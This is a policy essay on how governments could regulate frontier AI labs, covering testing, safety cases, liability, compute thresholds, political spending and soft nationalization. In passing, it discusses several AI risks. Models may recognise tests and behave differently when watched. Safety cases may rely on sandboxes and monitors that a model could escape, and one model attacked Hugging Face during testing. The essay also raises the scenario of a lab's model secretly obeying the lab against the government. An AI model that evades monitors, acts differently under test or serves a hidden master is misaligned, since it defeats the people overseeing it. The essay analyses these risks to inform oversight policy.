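American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards and can sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers, crashes some of them and publishes the results. It can order a recall if a car doesn't meet the standards. This works because dealers sell the government the same cars they sell everyone else, and because crashing a car into a concrete barrier stays informative from year to year. A government can't buy a closed AI model with its safeguards removed, and the hardest tests for AI models may stay informative for only a few months.

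State testing also fails if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. A frontier model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, so a regulator would also need records of how it behaves in ordinary use.

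### What makes frontier AI harder

There is no agreed standard for how safe a frontier model must be or how to prove it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that new best practice could later inform formal standards. But a law can come before a settled standard. In 1962, Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked, and the FDA did not set out in detail what counted as an adequate study until 1970.

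Speed is a more serious problem. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within ten months, or six for a priority one. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready for testing within three months. An AI regulator that took ten months to review a model would often be approving one that its maker had already replaced. Officials could save time by reviewing only what had changed since the last model. However, the 737 MAX was an update of an older aircraft, and the FAA missed the most important change when it reviewed the plane.

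People also discover some of a model's abilities only after its release. Medicines have a similar problem, and the FDA can withdraw a drug it approved early if later trials don't confirm the benefit. A lab can withdraw a closed model even faster, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't withdraw an open-weight one.

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a regulator that only checked models before sale would have acted too late. But drug law already deals with dangerous experiments. Before testing a new drug in people, a company must give the FDA its laboratory and animal results and wait 30 days in case the agency objects. A government could similarly require permission to start a risky training run. The United States has no such requirement, which is a gap in the law that better testers would not fill.

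Pay may be harder to fix. The ordinary US federal salary scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's employees received stock worth about $1.5 million each on average, though a few very large awards probably raise the average. Other regulators have narrowed such gaps. American bank supervisors have their own pay scales, Congress has let the FDA pay some scientists more than the ordinary scale allows, and drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work.

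Labs could also pay fees to help fund reviewers. A hundred reviewers at $1.5 million each would cost $150 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on compute. But officials would still lack the experience of training frontier models every day. Some would also hope to work for a lab later, and might be less strict with it as a result.

### Can a safety case shift the burden of proof?

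A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI labs, which should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A regulator that required a safety case could reject a model because the argument was unconvincing, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

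A lab might claim that its coding agent won't break into other companies' systems. It could argue that the agent lacks the ability, that a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) would contain it, or that monitors would stop it in time. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as test scores for the first and repeated failed attempts to escape the sandbox for the second. An official can then look for the weakest step, such as a sandbox that nobody has tested with the lab's newest model.

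On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would cover how the lab discourages bad behaviour in training, contains the model and monitors it. Under the proposed procedure, which Bu describes in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another member of the team would write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, training would stop automatically.

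The automatic stop would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since staff did respond to the June alarm but let the test go on. The written dissent might have helped more, because someone would have had to argue against continuing.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out internal and public deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. But company executives hold the vetoes, and the oversight bodies OpenAI mentions are also internal. The burden of proof has moved from OpenAI's safety staff to its training teams, but it hasn't moved from the state to OpenAI because no government official can reject a safety case.

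On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements that let four outside research organisations assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine claims about, for example, whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

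In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Even with full access, the assessors could verify a safety case but not refuse permission.

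### Who can judge one?

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone could judge a safety case properly. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let development continue. He expects labs would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

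Safety engineers have some of the same doubts. They usually begin by defining the conditions in which a system will operate, such as an airliner's maximum speed and altitude, but customers can ask a general-purpose model to do almost anything. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that such methods run into unsolved scientific problems when applied to highly capable AI.

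Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise. A fatal example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

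Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, whereas engineers in other industries start at the beginning of development. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this because it covers training. But AI may make paper safety more likely. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even if nobody understands them. They want decision-makers to show they can explain a safety case, challenge it and predict what would follow from it. They worked through two scenarios but haven't yet tried these tests on real decision-makers.

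The objection is strongest when a model can go ahead unless officials find a fault. If models needed approval, even a weak regulator could reject every safety case it didn't understand. But it would also block safe models, and few governments would tolerate that for long. Safety cases therefore reduce the number of testers a state needs, but it still needs a few people who can find the flaw in a plausible argument. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for taking approval regulation of frontier AI seriously, but says governments should make several preparations before applying it.

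### Liability and insurance

A government can also let a lab release what it likes and make it pay for any damage. If the law required the lab to carry insurance, insurers would have a reason to check its precautions and charge careless labs more. For example, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring and inspecting boilers in the United States in 1866, decades before most states regulated them.

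Officials need much less technical capacity to sue a lab, because a court looks at harm that has already happened. American states have begun to do so. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders approved its safeguards.

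A lab can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the lab is worth. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would accept some damage from training if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but not if the damage could be unlimited. Suppose a company worth $900 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $9 billion. Its incentive to prevent the disaster is therefore less than a tenth of what it should be.

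Insurance wouldn't close that gap, since no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Insurers wouldn't cover the worst nuclear accidents either, so Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has a short record, so they would have to test the models themselves. That would require the same scarce specialists the government needs. Liability is a better remedy for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim is identifiable and the damage is limited.

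### Rules that count computing power

Rules can instead depend on training compute, as parts of the EU, California and New York laws do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments would ideally regulate dangerous abilities directly, but often learn about them only after training. A lab must plan its compute in advance, so officials can use a threshold to identify which training runs to examine before the runs begin.

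Compute is also relatively easy to verify. Belfield suggests that data centres could report how customers use their chips, and describes a proposal to send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't reply in time might be busy with an unreported training run. Inspectors would learn nothing about the content of the work. Governments could bar companies that didn't comply from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

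Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it is becoming a worse one as algorithms improve. Belfield expects governments to raise compute thresholds so that they affect only a few frontier models, but higher thresholds would exempt models as dangerous as those previously covered. If thresholds stayed fixed, they would eventually cover many ordinary models as clusters grow.

Training compute also does not reflect what a model can do with a larger token budget. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that existing thresholds for compute or ability do little to determine which customers may use a powerful model.

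OpenAI wants mandatory national rules that are "capability-based" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules would target the danger more accurately than compute thresholds do, but the lab itself would usually have to measure the capability. A compute threshold is more useful for deciding which models to examine closely than for judging whether a model is safe.

Westover would use compute differently, by limiting how much of it labs devote to AI research, perhaps to a tenth of the level at the end of 2026. Officials wouldn't have to judge whether any particular model was safe, but they would have to distinguish research from serving customers, and both can run on the same chips.

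## Is the balance likely to move further towards the labs?

The labs already know more than governments about the newest models, and this gap will probably grow because those models now do part of the labs' research. But this knowledge would let a lab defy a government only if officials couldn't act in time with older powers, such as closing a building or cutting off its electricity. In 2026 American officials also found ways to control labs without owning them, and voters turned against the industry. Open-weight models weaken both labs' and governments' control.

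### Research behind closed doors

A lab can use a new model for months before selling it. OpenAI had never released the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, for example. Trump's June order gives officials no right to inspect a model at this stage.

That gap matters more as models do more AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they rest on ratings by Anthropic's own models and the company was preparing to sell shares. But a rating error would have to be very large, and new since February, to explain the whole rise.

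Having Claude lead a quarter of the work also doesn't speed up research very much. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). For a much bigger speedup, AI would have to speed up the rest too, including experiments that need scarce chips.

Automation could also weaken employees' ability to restrain the labs. Employees can refuse to work on a project, report it or quit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million political donation after massive pushback from staff, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A lab whose models did most of its research would have less reason to listen to its employees.

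### Could a company overpower nations?

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a small lead in AI could become decisive. As criminals and armies use AI to find software flaws, commit fraud or fly drones, governments will need similarly capable AI to stop them. Governments can currently choose between suppliers because the leading labs are within a few months of each other. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a huge difference in ability.

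If one lab's research becomes ten times as fast in January and its closest rival's does in April, the leading lab will have made progress by April that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. There may then be no other model that can defend the government against the leading lab's. That lab could sell the government a model that secretly obeys the lab, and the police and the military would depend on it. The lab could also keep its best model to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military.

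The argument depends heavily on how much research speeds up. If the pace only doubled, the same three-month lead would equal six months of progress at today's pace, which is close to the current gaps between labs. The argument also depends on rivals failing to catch up by hiring the leader's staff or stealing its model, and on the government failing to act in time.

The US government has acted quickly so far. The clear lead that Anthropic's models held in hacking ability lasted about a month, and in June officials forced the company to switch off two newer models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their computing power, so a lawful order to a few providers could stop much of their work. Police can also search offices and arrest executives without understanding how a model works.

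But officials can stop a lab from developing weapons only if they know it is doing so. Inspectors could find the factories and suppliers that a lab would need to build missiles, while a lab developing cyberweapons might need only the computers it already used. And if the government's networks relied on the leading lab's model for protection, officials might hesitate to act against that lab.

Cotra suggests requiring labs to sell any model they use internally, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check that labs follow both rules. The first rule would prevent a lab from gaining a secret lead, but it conflicts with restricted release, since Anthropic would have had to offer Mythos's hacking abilities to anyone who could pay. Requiring labs to offer such models to the government and vetted customers instead would avoid that. Cotra also considers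 keeping several companies at a similar level, but warns that a tighter race would leave them less time for safety work.

### What governments could lose for good

Even if no company pulls far ahead, governments may wait too long. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether a government that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. He considers a demanding form of restraint, in which states would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check that rival states did the same. He lists 15 developments that could make this harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

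| How easily governments could reverse it | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; a lab trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone publishes its weights |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |

Governments can restrict a frontier model most easily before it is trained. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it afterwards, so a government that waited would have to monitor far more computers. It also couldn't rely on an order to delete the model, because labs make many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

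Better algorithms would make training itself harder to detect by reducing the number of chips it needs. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. If a model now takes 100,000 chips one month to train, then after three years at the lowest rate, about 3,700 chips could do it in the same time. At the highest rate, one chip could in principle do it in two weeks. That rate is unlikely to last, but even the lowest would let many more organisations train such a model.

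If Barnett's ratings are right, governments should worry less about lobbying than about research and the spread of chips and models. Voters can remove politicians who are too close to a lab, but an algorithm stays known once researchers discover it. Lobbying could still cause permanent harm by delaying action until one of the irreversible changes has happened.

Chips are already hard to track. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce didn't add the company to its trade blacklist until November 2026. Barnett recommends chips that report their location, and export controls that keep chip production in a few places. Both would cost little compared with a halt in AI development.

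Even if governments lost the ability to verify a worldwide halt, they could still fine a lab or ban its products. Barnett accepts that his measures matter less to governments that rely on liability or on labs' own reports.

### What the industry's money bought

Rising revenue gives labs more to spend on politics and makes fixed fines easier to ignore. Legislators can prevent the second problem by tying fines to turnover, as the EU does with its maximum fine. California's maximum stays the same however large a lab becomes.

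In the 2026 elections, people in the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, as did each of the founders of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

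Dario Amodei gave Public First's network $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, by NDTV Profit's count. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed for Congress won, compared with at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

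The close races are better evidence. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In South Carolina's Senate race, two pro-industry groups spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

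It may work better at stopping laws, because an opponent has several chances to block or dilute a bill before it passes. An industry that likes the current rules doesn't need many victories. But the industry will face new opponents in the House, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both supported by Public First.

### Public pressure

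In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Trapnell (2026) counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and voters favoured restrictions or bans in all but one (*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio cities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of the power of the largest campuses the labs are building.

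These votes have had little effect on total computing power so far. A town can usually only send a data centre to another town. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Developers expected to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027, about 17 times as much.

State governments can do more because they control permits and taxes over a much larger area. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion, and that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end it. Democrats took full control of six more states in November.

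However, much of the anger concerns electricity bills, water and noise. A lab could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power, without letting anyone inspect its models. Congress has more influence over whether public pressure leads to oversight of the models themselves. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

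### Control without ownership

Under soft nationalization, a government controls private labs without owning them, through many partial measures such as contracts, security rules and limits on customers. The idea predates the events of 2026. Its proponents expected the US government to treat advanced AI as vital to national security, but they thought that seizing some of the world's largest companies would be legally difficult and might destroy the competition that drives their progress. They therefore expected officials to add measures as their worries grew.

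| Predicted lever | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government testing before release | In use, by agreement |
| Defence contracts | In use with several labs |
| Bans on foreign customers | Used against Anthropic for 18 days in June |
| Official approval of a lab's customers | Used with Anthropic and OpenAI in June |
| Permission for large training runs | Not used |
| Government shares in a lab | Discussed, but not bought |
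| Government seats on a lab's board | No known case |

Presidents can also influence a company's leadership informally. Lau and colleagues report that in November Trump lobbied Nvidia's directors to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive, and that they did so 11 days after he resigned. Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models, but the labs depend on those chips.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicted that US officials would first demand information from the labs, then require them to get permission for releases, and later direct some of their work. Full nationalization would become a serious option only after a crisis or if the other measures failed. The Chinese state already steers companies through registration, procurement and access to computing power, so it has even less need to seize them.

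This theory was better at predicting which tools governments would use than the order in which they would use them. In June American officials were already approving customers while most of their information still came from voluntary agreements. They then lifted the export controls, which shows that officials can adopt a tool in a crisis and drop it a few weeks later. In September the White House turned to a voluntary accord. The Cairo Review had predicted that the Fable dispute would strengthen the case for formal review and mandatory reporting. Members of Congress have since proposed both, but Congress had passed neither by early December.

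### Prepare now, regulate later?

A government with better information and more specialists would need to improvise less. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Under its proposals, governments would protect whistleblowers, pay for more testers, recruit a reserve of private experts for emergencies and require labs to report on their models.

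They also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading reasoning model.

Winter and Bullock assume that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though nobody knows how. Since building institutions takes years, they argue that even a measure with a 5% chance of helping is worth paying for. That reasoning justifies a large budget, but it doesn't help a government decide how to spend it, because almost any measure might have a 5% chance of helping and the same specialists can't carry out all of them.

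Winter and Bullock would delay binding limits until the need is clear. The main objection is that this may be too late. Barnett expects no reliable warning before a point of no return. By the time the danger was obvious, a lab might already have trained a model that nobody could recall. One answer, which Winter and Bullock mention, is to write rules now that take effect if a model crosses a stated threshold. Somebody would still have to measure whether a model had crossed it, and Anthropic has struggled to define its own threshold for automated research.

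The US government has been better at postponing regulation than at preparing for it, as CAISI's flat budget shows. Political conditions can also change faster than experts expect. In April, Winter and Bullock wrote that a moratorium on data-centre construction had no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the US or Europe. By the end of the year, Texas had temporarily stopped approving new connections and dozens of towns had voted for restrictions. A government responding to sudden public demand will probably write better rules if it has already hired people who understand the technology.

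### Models that neither side controls

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI's results for Kimi K3 roughly fit this estimate. Neither a lab nor a government can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Downloadable models lag only a short time behind closed ones, which limits what a lab can gain by keeping its model closed. If Anthropic restricts a model with a new hacking ability, defenders may have about four months to repair their software before anyone can download something similar. A government that blocks a closed model gains little more time, unless it can also persuade other developers not to publish similar models or prevent them from doing so. Its order may also lead foreign customers to choose models that the government can't switch off. The Cairo Review predicted that the Fable dispute would make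 Chinese open-weight models more attractive for this reason.

Open weights also help states that would otherwise depend on a single supplier. They are one of the best reasons to doubt that a company could keep a decisive lead at the present pace of research. But the lag between open models and the labs' released models understates the labs' advantage if they keep better models internally. In Cotra's scenario, where research goes ten times as fast, a four-month lag would amount to 40 months of progress at today's pace.

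### When the government is the danger

A government could also take over the labs' power and use it to stay in office. A president who wants to spy on opponents or ignore an election result now needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some will refuse. Models trained to obey whoever commands them could replace those who refuse. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalization much more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive branch having a lot of control over the values that labs train into their models.

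The events of 2026 give some support to this worry. Officials chose customers without publishing their criteria and told government testers to stop releasing assessments. Winter and Bullock also cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, where they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They left wider emergency powers out of their proposal because of such dangers.

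Abuse would be harder if one agency tested models, another ordered restrictions, and courts and Congress could see the evidence. Winter and Bullock think better testing adds little to a government's power to oppress people, so a government can improve its technical capacity without giving the president much more authority. Dividing control this way would slow decisions, and a dangerous model could spread while the agencies argued. Short emergency orders that expire unless a court or Congress extends them would reduce that risk.

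Winter and Bullock also suggest that governments should use only models that refuse illegal orders, much as Cotra wants labs to train models to obey the law. Such a model could have met the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" and still refused an unlawful command. But the model would have to decide what is lawful, sometimes on questions lawyers disagree about. The D.C. Circuit's majority also treated the possibility of a model refusing mid-operation as a danger in itself. Congress would probably have to specify that a supplier isn't a security risk merely because its model won't break the law.
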